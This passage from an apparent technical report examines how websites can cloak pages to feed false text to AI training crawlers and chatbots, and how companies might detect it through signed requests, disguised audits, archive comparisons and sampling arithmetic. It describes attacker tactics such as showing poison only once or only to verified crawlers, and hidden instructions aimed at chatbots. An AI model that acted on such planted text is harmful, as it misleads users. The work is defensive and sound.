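Amazon raised a similar complaint about Comet, Perplexity's browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking a federal anti-hacking law by failing to disclose when the assistant was shopping. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but an appeals court lifted that order on August 4.

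The appeals court's reasoning depended on where the requests came from. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Comet browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court declined to reconsider in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

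The ruling gives little protection to an anonymous crawler in an AI company's own data centre, because the company's machines request the pages. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges also left open other kinds of claim against Perplexity and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

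An assistant like the one in the Comet browser is much harder to target with misleading content than GPTBot. Its requests come from the user's own IP address and browser, so a site may have to show the user the same misleading content, unless the site recognizes the assistant from the way it clicks and scrolls.

### What anonymity protects

In the notation C(u, π), where a server's response depends on the page u and the visitor π, a perfectly disguised crawler would have the same π as a reader. The server could still send the crawler false text, but it would have to send readers the same text. The museum's staff or a visitor might then notice the false paragraph and have it removed, which a page tailored to the crawler is designed to prevent.

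An attacker could respond by showing the false paragraph to a random share p of visitors. Suppose a page receives N visits from readers and m visits from the disguised crawler. On average, the crawler collects p × m false copies and readers see p × N of them, so

readers exposed per planted copy = (p × N) ÷ (p × m) = N ÷ m

If 300 people read the lighthouse page each month and the crawler visits once, an average of 300 readers see the false paragraph for each time the crawler copies it. This ratio is the same whether the share p of visitors shown the paragraph is 100% or 1%. Lowering p only makes the attacker wait longer. The protection is weakest on pages that hardly anyone reads, where an attacker could leave the text in public view anyway.

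Anonymity also makes it harder to single out one company. A server can't send the false history to GPTBot and the true one to ClaudeBot if both look like Chrome.

A training crawler's pace and volume would often show that it is a program. An attacker could then send the false paragraph to every visitor that looks automated, without knowing which company runs the crawler. The attack would no longer single out one company, but people would still not see the false text. To prevent this, a company would need to use real browsers, household IP addresses and slow, irregular visits. That would cost far more than ordinary crawling and resemble the methods of the scrapers that sites are trying to keep out.

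A site that detects a disguised crawler may also block it or send it decoy content. The case for anonymity is therefore strongest for a small number of carefully disguised visits and weak for a whole crawl.

### How signed requests work

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a proposed standard that describes how a crawler can sign its requests cryptographically. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted their text, and the September 1, 2026 version is a draft that may still change.

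The crawler's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. The operator publishes its public keys in a **key directory**, a file at a fixed location on its own website. A signed request for the museum's lighthouse page might look like this, with the long codes left out:

```
GET /lighthouse HTTP/1.1
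Host: museum.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796475600;
    keyid="..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the website that holds the key directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the name of the site receiving the request (`@authority`) and the Signature-Agent entry. It also identifies the key and gives the signature's creation and expiry times in seconds since 1970, here an hour apart. The last line is the signature.

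The museum's server, or its CDN, checks the request as follows:

1. Read the Signature-Agent line and fetch the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless a recent copy is already in storage.
2. Find the public key that matches `keyid`.
3. Rebuild the signed text from the request and check the signature against it.
4. Check that the signature has not expired.

If someone changes the Signature-Agent line to another company's address, the check fails because that company's directory doesn't contain the forger's key. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A signature that covers only the fields in the example works for any page on the same site until it expires, so anyone who sees the request could reuse it there. An operator can prevent this by signing the page's path as well. An operator can replace its keys without losing its identity, which depends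 on the directory's address. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately, so the operator has to remove it from the directory and wait for servers to refresh their copies.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that directory signed the request, not that the operator is honest or that the site should admit the crawler. A missing signature proves nothing either, because most web requests are unsigned.

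Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for its user, was signing its requests, and some Google programs now do so experimentally. Cloudflare lets crawlers identify themselves with signatures instead of a published address list. The draft lists several software implementations and a demonstration server but not the companies whose crawlers sign, so it doesn't show how many training crawlers have adopted the method.

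### What a signature tells an attacker

An impostor can copy GPTBot's name but not its signature. With signing, a site that had been refusing every visitor using that name could safely admit the real crawler, and more genuine pages would then reach the corpus.

But an intruder on the museum's server can run the same check as the museum. The intruder would learn from a valid signature that the request came from the company they want to mislead, not from a researcher or a suspicious member of staff. Sending special pages to recognized crawlers is even an expected use of the system, as Meunier and Major list "Providing different content to bots" among the things sites may do with signatures.

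Signatures would add little to an attacker's ability to target GPTBot and ClaudeBot, because their companies already publish network addresses, and malware has used Google's to recognize its crawlers. They would make more difference for crawlers that share rented cloud addresses with other customers, which sites have had no reliable way to recognize. The draft also advises operators to use separate keys for agents that they want sites to distinguish. This would help site owners set more precise rules, but it would also help attackers target specific agents.

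Requiring signatures would make investigators' work harder. Schmalbach and Lane could read TIME's advertisements because the magazine's server accepted a crawler's name that wasn't theirs. If it had demanded a signature, they would have needed help from an AI company. If a crawler's signature covers only the site's name, though, site owners such as the museum's staff could copy a recent one from their own server's records and use it to request other pages before it expires. They would then see what their server sends to that crawler, unless the intruder's code also checked the network address.

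The signature proves the crawler's identity to the server, but it doesn't verify the page the server returns. The encrypted connection protects the page from changes in transit, but not from a false paragraph that was already in it when it left the server.

Sites could sign their pages too. The draft already recommends signing key directories, with a signature that covers a hash of the file and the name of the site. If the museum signed every page this way, two different signed copies from the same minute would be lasting evidence that its server had sent both. An AI company could show them to the museum or to another company more convincingly than ordinary copies, which it could have edited. Signing wouldn't prevent tailoring, however. An intruder who controls the server could probably sign the false page as well, and someone would still have to obtain the second copy.

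### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets a visitor prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Meunier and Major leave anonymous credentials out of their draft and suggest that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should use something else. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard from 2024, already uses this kind of cryptography to let people prove to a website that they have passed a check elsewhere.

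In one version, a trusted organization, the issuer, has a private number d and publishes the numbers e and n. A crawler's operator chooses a random token t and hides it by multiplying it by another random number r, raised to the power e. The issuer checks that the operator is on its approved list and signs the hidden token by raising it to the power d:

(t × r^e)^d = t^d × r (mod n)

The operator divides by r, which leaves t^d, a valid signature on t. Real systems first process the token to prevent forgery. The crawler later sends t and t^d to the museum's server, which can check the signature with e and n. The issuer never saw t, so even if it helped the museum, the two could not work out which operator had received that token. The issuer can still limit how many tokens it gives each operator, and thus how many pages each can request.

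Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used such tokens. If their crawlers also shared network addresses and ran similar software, a server could tell that an approved crawler had arrived, but not which company it belonged to. An attacker targeting one company would have to mislead all three. The padlock maker, who wants every chatbot to recommend its padlock, would lose nothing, because its server could still use the token to tell crawlers from people.

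Crawlers could hide among readers only if people's browsers carried the same tokens. An owner could then limit how often each visitor came, but she couldn't refuse visitors collecting text for training because she couldn't tell which ones they were. The issuer could add a label such as "training" to the crawlers' tokens, but an intruder who had taken over the museum's server could read that label, along with any other fact about a visitor that the server can use to grant or refuse access. Better cryptography can limit which facts the server receives, but it can't keep those facts from an intruder who controls the server.

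### A declared crawl with an undeclared audit

An AI company could instead declare its main crawler and send a second, anonymous one to a small sample of the same pages. If the two crawlers received different text, the company could investigate before training on it. Because the sample would be small, the second crawler could use real browsers and visit slowly, which is how anonymity works best. Site owners would keep their control over the crawl that supplies the training data.

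The objection is that the company would be breaking its promise to declare its crawlers. Cloudflare's rules for well-behaved bots prohibit tactics meant to avoid detection, with no exception for good motives. A site owner who finds a disguised visitor from an AI company cannot tell whether it is checking for poison or taking text the owner refused to provide, and any scraper caught in disguise could claim to be an auditor. If Cloudflare reacted as it did to Perplexity, the company could lose its verified status and, with it, access to far more pages than the audit had checked.

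A company could meet part of this objection by auditing only pages that the site had already given to its declared crawler, obeying the same robots.txt rules and stopping at any block page. It could also delete the second copy after the comparison and never train on it. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing the reverse, using a disguised crawler to reach pages that owners had refused. An audit with these limits would take no text that the owner had withheld, but it would still add some load and misrepresent to the server who was requesting the pages.

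The company could also announce the audit in its crawler documentation without identifying each visit, much as shops tell their staff to expect mystery shoppers. Owners would then know that the company also made undeclared visits, but they couldn't recognize those visits in their logs, so they would have to trust the company to keep within its limits. An independent auditor could inspect the company's records and publish the number of undeclared requests, which would give owners some evidence beyond the company's word.

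Some owners might still object, and the company could let them opt out. Attackers would opt out as well, so the company would have to either exclude unaudited sites from its corpus or accept them on trust. Excluding them would pressure honest owners to allow disguised visits, and accepting them would let attackers easily avoid the check.

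## Cross-checking against independent crawls

A cross-check compares the copy of a page that a crawler received with a copy that another visitor obtained by a different route. If a museum's server sent GPTBot a false paragraph about a lighthouse, the comparison can reveal it only if the server did not send it to the other visitor. Two matching copies may both be false, so the choice of the other visitor matters more than the software that compares the texts.

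### Where a second copy can come from

OpenAI could visit the page again at nearly the same time with a browser that doesn't name the company, as in the undeclared audit. It could look the page up in a public archive, such as Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that lets anyone view old copies of web pages. It could also ask another AI company what its crawler received, or use reports from the browsers of people who read the page.

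The table shows which of these would expose the false paragraph, assuming that a second copy exists and dates from about the same time.

| Source of the second copy | Server sends the paragraph only to GPTBot | Server sends it to every declared AI crawler | Server sends it to every visitor that seems automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared browser | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the browser passes for a person |
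| Common Crawl | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Internet Archive | Exposed | Exposed, unless the server also targets the archive | Probably missed |
| Another AI company | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Readers' browsers | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

### What search engines learned about cloaking

In 2006, Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* described a way to catch search spam by comparing four copies of each page, two requested as a browser and two as Googlebot. They had found earlier that about 9% of the pages ranking high for popular searches sent crawlers and browsers different content. Much of this was harmless, as when some sites left advertising links out of the crawler's copy. Wu and Davison wanted to find only the differences that could deceive a search engine.

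To limit downloads, the researchers first fetched two copies of each page, one as a crawler and one as a browser. They kept a page as a candidate only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words that the browser's copy lacked. Of 4.4 million pages listed in a web directory, 8.3% met this test, and they downloaded two more copies of only these pages. This took about 9.5 million downloads, compared with 17.5 million for fetching four copies of every page. A trained classifier then examined all four copies of each candidate.

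The researchers checked 400 candidates by hand. Of the pages the classifier had marked as deceptive, 91.5% were, and it had found 82.7% of the deceptive pages. With only the first two copies, it found 90% of the deceptive pages, but only 77% of the pages it marked were deceptive.

An AI company could save browser visits the same way today. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a rule that flagged any difference in text found every planted change and flagged at most 9% of sites. A company could fetch each page once with a browser and make two more visits only where the text differed, for an average of about 1.2 browser visits per page instead of three.

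However, Wu and Davison's filter would be a poor defence against subtle poisoning. They expected it to work because spammers are "ambitious" and stuff pages with extra keywords, but someone who changes the lighthouse's opening year adds no keywords. The filter also ignored words containing digits, so it would miss the changed date.

Spammers soon learned to hide from investigators too. Wang and Ma (2006), in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, described sites that showed spam only to people who arrived from a search result, so an investigator who typed in the address saw an innocent page. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, therefore visited each page as a searcher who had clicked on a result, as Googlebot, and as a direct visitor. They checked 47 million search results over five months.

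Cloaking was heavily concentrated in certain searches. On Google, 9.4% of results for drug names were cloaked, compared with about 1% for trending searches. The share was 61% for the search "viagra 50mg canada" and 7% for the median drug search. A random sample of the web would have shown little of what people searching for cheap drugs encountered.

### Why spammers were easier to catch

Wang and colleagues sent their requests as Googlebot from an ordinary IP address, so a site that checked addresses would have detected that they were not from Google. To measure the effect, they fetched a sample of 20,000 cloaked pages again through Google Translate, which requests pages from Google's own network. More than half of the cloaked results depended on an address check, but the original comparison had caught all of them.

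It worked because the spammers could make money only by sending the scam to people who clicked on a search result, so the researchers always received the scam when they visited as searchers. If the server recognized their fake Googlebot and sent it a harmless page instead, that page still differed from the scam.

A poisoner has the opposite incentive, which is to show readers the honest page and only the crawler the false one. The server can safely send the honest page to anyone impersonating the crawler, so the reassuring result from 2011 does not carry over to outsiders looking for poisoned pages. An AI company is in a better position because it already has the copy its real crawler received and lacks only the copy a reader would get.

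That copy can be hard to obtain too. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues acquired ten cloaking programs, which sold for between $167 and $13,188, for their 2016 study *Cloak of Visibility*. Some came with lists of IP addresses to deceive. One list, updated twice a day, contained 54,166 addresses of search engine crawlers. Another covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of cloud providers, universities and security companies. An auditor who browses from a data centre or a campus may therefore receive the page meant for crawlers.

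The researchers responded by visiting each page three times with each of 11 combinations of browser and network, including home and mobile connections. Their classifier detected 82% of the cloaked pages in a labelled collection and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others. The true detection rate was probably higher, since some pages labelled as cloaked had gone offline or did not cloak. The method requires 33 visits per page, which is practical only for a small sample.

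### Archives as witnesses

Looking up a page in Common Crawl requires no new visit to the site and no disguised crawler. But CCBot identifies itself by name, as GPTBot does, and an attacker who wants to reach as many models as possible has good reason to send both crawlers the same planted text. Comparing the two copies would then not reveal the tampering. Common Crawl also has gaps because many sites block CCBot.

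Comparing two finished corpora can be even less informative. If the false paragraph appears in both FineWeb and C4, which draw on Common Crawl, both copies may come from a single visit by its crawler, CCBot. An investigator would have to trace each copy back to the request that produced it before counting the agreement as evidence.

The Internet Archive collects pages for people to read, so someone attacking AI models might not think to send it false content. Its copies can still be unreliable, because sites can recognize web archives' crawlers and serve them different content, as Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*.

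When a crawled page differs from an archived copy, the cause is usually an ordinary edit rather than deception. An archive may have saved the museum's page three weeks before GPTBot visited, and the staff may have rewritten it in between. Research that Wu and Davison cite found that about 40% of web pages changed within a week.

Archived copies from before and after the crawl are more useful. Suppose the copies from May and July have no paragraph about a shipwreck, but the page GPTBot received in June does. That difference is a good reason to look at the page more closely, though it doesn't prove tailoring, because the staff could have added the paragraph and then removed it. Finding the difference takes the company almost no effort.

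Comparing hashes would not work for such a search. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues tested whether archived pages have fixity, meaning that they stay unaltered after capture. They downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days and hashed each download. Of these pages, 88.45% produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash on every download.

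Ordinary causes can explain this without tampering. Archives add banners to the pages they display and rewrite links so that images load from the archive. An old page may start to display a different copy of an image after the archive acquires one. Scripts can also produce a different result each time they run. The researchers hashed everything a browser loaded, including images and style sheets, so the words on most of these pages may have stayed the same. A cross-check should extract the main text from both copies and measure how much it differs.

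Even then, the comparison doesn't show which copy is right. Nelson, a co-author of the hashing study, adapts an old joke about clocks: "The person with two archives is never sure." There is less uncertainty with tailored pages, because the aim is to find out what readers were shown. If a reader's copy and a crawler's copy from the same minute differ, the reader's copy is the right one.

### Other companies and ordinary readers

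OpenAI and Anthropic could compare what GPTBot and ClaudeBot received without exchanging the pages. Each could split a page's text into short runs of words, hash them and send the other company the hashes. If few hashes matched, the companies could investigate. Both crawlers would visit under their own names, so neither company would have to disguise a visit or break a promise to site owners.

Cross-checking against an independent crawl would catch only an attacker who singles out one company. Such an attacker could evade the check by deceiving both crawlers, but would then no longer be targeting that company alone.

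Coverage would again be incomplete. Of the 4,705 popular sites that Chen and colleagues measured, 1,522 refused requests under at least one of the eight AI crawler names, but only 726 refused all eight. On the other 796 sites, about 17% of the total, some AI crawlers might get a page that others are refused, although genuine crawlers would probably be refused less often than the study's imitations. The companies would also have to reveal which pages they had collected. Zhang and colleagues note that operators of commercial crawlers publish neither what they fetch nor what they store.

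Comparing chatbots' answers is a poor cross-check because several chatbots use Google's copies of pages. If Gemini and Qwen both repeat the same false opening time, both may have taken it from a single visit by Googlebot.

Readers' browsers could supply a more independent copy. In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) designed a detection system that runs on the user's side, arguing that existing approaches could not detect IP-based cloaking. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested that volunteers' browsers could anonymously report a digest (a short code summarizing the page) whenever someone clicked a search result. If the digest didn't match the crawler's copy, the search engine would crawl the page again to rule out an ordinary update.

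An AI company that makes a browser, as OpenAI does, could use this method on its training data. The attacker's server could not single out the auditors, because they would be real readers. But people also open private pages, and a digest must not reveal what was on them. Dishonest users could also send false digests to get a rival's page removed. Invernizzi and colleagues propose trusting the majority of reports, which requires several readers for each page. A small museum's page about a lighthouse might not have enough readers who use the company's browser.

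### How many flags would be correct

Suppose a company checks a million sites and 1 in 1,000 serves tailored pages. Chen and colleagues found text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers at a similar rate, on 4 of 4,705 sites. Suppose also that the company's software performs as well as theirs, finding 97% of tailored pages and wrongly flagging 0.9% of sites that don't tailor their pages.

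Tailored sites flagged: 1,000 × 0.97 = 970

Honest sites flagged: 999,000 × 0.009 ≈ 8,991

Share of flags that are correct: 970 ÷ (970 + 8,991) ≈ 10%

Because honest sites far outnumber sites that cloak, nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, even though the software wrongly flags fewer than one honest site in a hundred. Search researchers had an easier task because they looked where cloaking was common. Invernizzi and colleagues found it in 11.7% of search results for luxury goods. At that rate, more than 90% of their classifier's flags would be correct.

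Repeating the comparison a few days later helps. When Chen and colleagues fetched flagged pages again, 90% of the alterations they had found under AI crawlers' names recurred, but only 5 of the 41 false alarms from their ordinary Chrome requests did. Applied to the example:

Tailored sites flagged twice: 970 × 0.90 = 873

Honest sites flagged twice: 8,991 × 5 ÷ 41 ≈ 1,096

Share of flags that are correct: 873 ÷ (873 + 1,096) ≈ 44%

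The company would have about 2,000 sites to examine instead of 10,000, but it would miss another 97 tailored ones. The 44% share of correct flags is a rough figure because the sample contained so few false alarms. The true rate at which false alarms recur could plausibly be from 4 to 26%, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from about 70% down to 27%.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats page churn as the only source of false alarms. Some sites send crawlers different text for innocent reasons, such as using a simpler layout for anything that isn't a browser. Chen and colleagues' software flagged 3.2 to 4.6% of sites visited under AI crawlers' names, and most of those differences would recur on a second visit. In a million sites, roughly 29,000 to 41,000 would be flagged twice. If 873 of them were tailored in the sense that matters here, they would make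 up only 2 or 3% of the flagged sites.

Software can filter out many of the innocent differences between copies by classifying the type of change. A crawler's copy that has only lost its menus, for example, contains no new claim. Chen and colleagues' program correctly classified 99.9% of the changes it detected on their test pages, so a company could set shortened pages aside and concentrate on added or replaced text. The company would then miss a page made misleading by a deletion, such as a product review without its warnings.

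A company could also request the page under the name of an unknown bot. If that bot received the same text as GPTBot, the site probably has one version for all automated visitors. But an attacker who sends false text to everything that seems automated would pass the same test, so the company would still need to read the added text.

### Which pages to check

A company cannot make extra visits to every page in a crawl of billions. Suppose it has a billion documents and compares a random million of them with readers' copies. If 250 of the billion are poisoned, about the number that planted a simple backdoor in training experiments, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

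1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 0.22

So the company would have a 22% chance of encountering the attack, and would still have to recognize the difference. To raise the chance to 95%, it would have to check about 12 million documents.

A clean result would also provide little reassurance. If a million randomly chosen documents all pass a perfect check, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million are tailored. A billion documents could still include nearly 3,000 tailored ones.

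Random checks are much better at finding large attacks than small ones. If an attacker needed 50,000 poisoned documents, as in one of the experiments with AI agents, the sample would contain about 50 of them. A single false page about the lighthouse would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked.

Choosing pages by risk can change these odds dramatically. Imagine that the company can identify the riskiest 1% of its documents, ten million in all, and that this group contains just 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. A random million from the group would include at least one of the 25 with a probability of

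1 − (1 − 0.1)^25 ≈ 0.93

The company does the same amount of work and needs only a rough idea of where to look, as Wang and colleagues had when they searched for drug names. Nobody has a comparable list for AI poisoning because no covert case has been confirmed, but some signs of risk can be inferred from how an attack would work.

A paragraph inserted by an intruder is new text on an old page, so a company can compare each page with its own earlier crawl for free and give priority to pages with added passages. Domains that recently changed hands deserve attention for the same reason. Pages that are almost the only source on their subject also deserve attention, because nothing else in the corpus would contradict a false claim there. An AI company might also check pages about itself and its competitors, where someone has an obvious motive to influence one company's model.

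Pages that the curation pipeline will discard are not worth checking. But the filters often run months after the crawl, and the second copy of a page has to be made at nearly the same time as the first. The company would therefore need to run at least the filters that take less compute during the crawl, before deciding which pages to visit again.

Part of the budget should still go to random pages. An attacker who learned which signs of risk the company looks for could avoid them, for example by choosing a domain that had belonged to the same owner for years. A random sample also lets the company estimate how common tailored pages are, which it cannot do from a sample chosen for risk.

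### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can defeat every cross-check by showing the false text to everyone. Forcing the attacker to do so is a partial success for the defence if someone would object to the text, but it does not help against claims as bland as those in the padlock maker's reviews.

A subtler attacker could serve the false text only once. The museum's server could send GPTBot the false paragraph on its first visit and the real page on every later visit. A reader's copy fetched at the time of that first visit would still expose the paragraph. But if the company waited for the difference to recur before acting, it would dismiss the paragraph as an ordinary change to the page. Requiring a repeat visit, which raised the share of correct flags from 10% to 44%, would therefore miss this attack. Two of the ten cloaking programs that Invernizzi and colleagues examined already had a similar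 feature, which could limit how often a visitor saw the hidden page within a given time.

A company can avoid this weakness by using repeat visits to judge a site but not to decide which text to exclude. A difference that recurs is stronger evidence against the site. Whether or not it recurs, the company can leave out of its corpus any text that appears in the crawler's copy but in no reader's copy.

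If an attacker serves false text only to verified crawlers, outsiders can't detect it with their own crawls, but the company that runs the crawler can. Outsiders can sometimes get around this by having a company's machines fetch the page, as Wang and colleagues did with Google Translate and Chen and colleagues did with Anthropic's fetcher. That works for programs that open pages on request, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell GPTBot to visit a particular page and then see what it received. The company, or an auditor with access to its records, therefore has to check the training data.

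The attacker might also try to detect the audit. If an unfamiliar browser requests an obscure page seconds after every GPTBot visit, the attacker could identify it as the auditor's and have the server send it the false text too. The company can vary the delay and sometimes send the browser before the crawler. Longer delays cause more false alarms because the page is more likely to have changed between visits.

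Software that measures how much of a page has changed can still miss very small changes, such as a wrong year. A company could have a language model list the dates, prices and names in both copies and compare the lists, at least for pages in the riskiest group. This might find the wrong year, but it would also flag every honest price update.

### What to do with a flagged page

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged page. Wu and Davison preferred to miss some cloaked pages rather than flag legitimate ones, because a search engine penalty can ruin a site's business. Leaving a page out of a corpus doesn't penalize anyone, so dropping flagged pages may be a reasonable precaution even if only 3% of flags are correct.

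Dropping every flagged page, however, would remove some kinds of text more than others. Chen and colleagues found altered text most often on the thousand most popular sites, and on 7.5% of shopping sites but only 0.9% of government sites. It would also discard the museum's genuine history of the lighthouse along with the false paragraph, perhaps leaving the corpus with no account of the lighthouse.

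The company could instead keep only the sentences that appear in both copies. This would remove the false paragraph, along with rotating headlines and advertisements, which are no loss. It would also respect the promise never to train on the undeclared copy, because the site had given all the remaining text to the declared crawler. The method can't restore a sentence that the server removed from the crawler's copy, and it leaves a gap where the server replaced one.

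Chen and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for chatbots that look up pages. The chatbot would also fetch the page as a browser and flag any text found only in its own copy. It could then ignore the requirement to book the lighthouse through a particular tour company, or tell the user that the museum's website shows this requirement to AI systems but not to people. The second fetch would add some delay, but the chatbot would need it only for the few pages it was about to rely on.

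The company needs stronger evidence before it contacts the site or blocks it. For example, the difference should recur from several networks, and a person should have read both copies. If someone has broken into the museum's server, the staff will want to know, and they may be able to tell from their logs which other crawlers received the paragraph. The company should also search its corpus for the same passage on other sites and check more of the museum's pages, because an attacker who needs hundreds of documents probably altered more than one.

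### Signed responses

If sites signed their pages, a company that reported a tailored page could show that its copy came from someone with the museum's key. The museum could still say that the two versions come from different days. A signature can include a time, but the server chooses it, so an independent timestamp would be stronger evidence. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) point out in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages* that services which record timestamps in a blockchain, a shared public ledger, accept files but not web addresses. Such a service can confirm that the company had a certain file by a certain date, but not that the museum's website ever sent it, so the company would need the signature as well.

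Archives have a related weakness. In *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) observe that the information for checking an archive's pages, when there is any, usually comes from the archive itself. Someone who altered a stored page could alter that information too. They propose publishing it independently. Common Crawl or an AI company could do the same with hashes of the pages it collects, computed from the stored files rather than from pages displayed in a browser. Anyone could then detect later tampering, but the hashes would not reveal that a page was already false when it was collected.

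None of this stops a server from signing two different pages. To prevent that, a site would have to commit publicly to a single version. The museum could add a page's hash to a public log each time the page changed, and crawlers could reject any page whose hash was missing from the log. An intruder would then have to log the false page's hash, and the staff or an outside monitor might notice an entry the staff hadn't made. If the intruder showed crawlers a false log, anyone who compared it with the log shown to others would see the difference.

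Such a log could work for a page that changes twice a year. It would fail for pages that a server builds anew for each visitor, which include most news homepages and online shops. A site owner who wants to deceive crawlers would also not keep a log, and a company that accepted only logged pages would have to exclude nearly all of the web.
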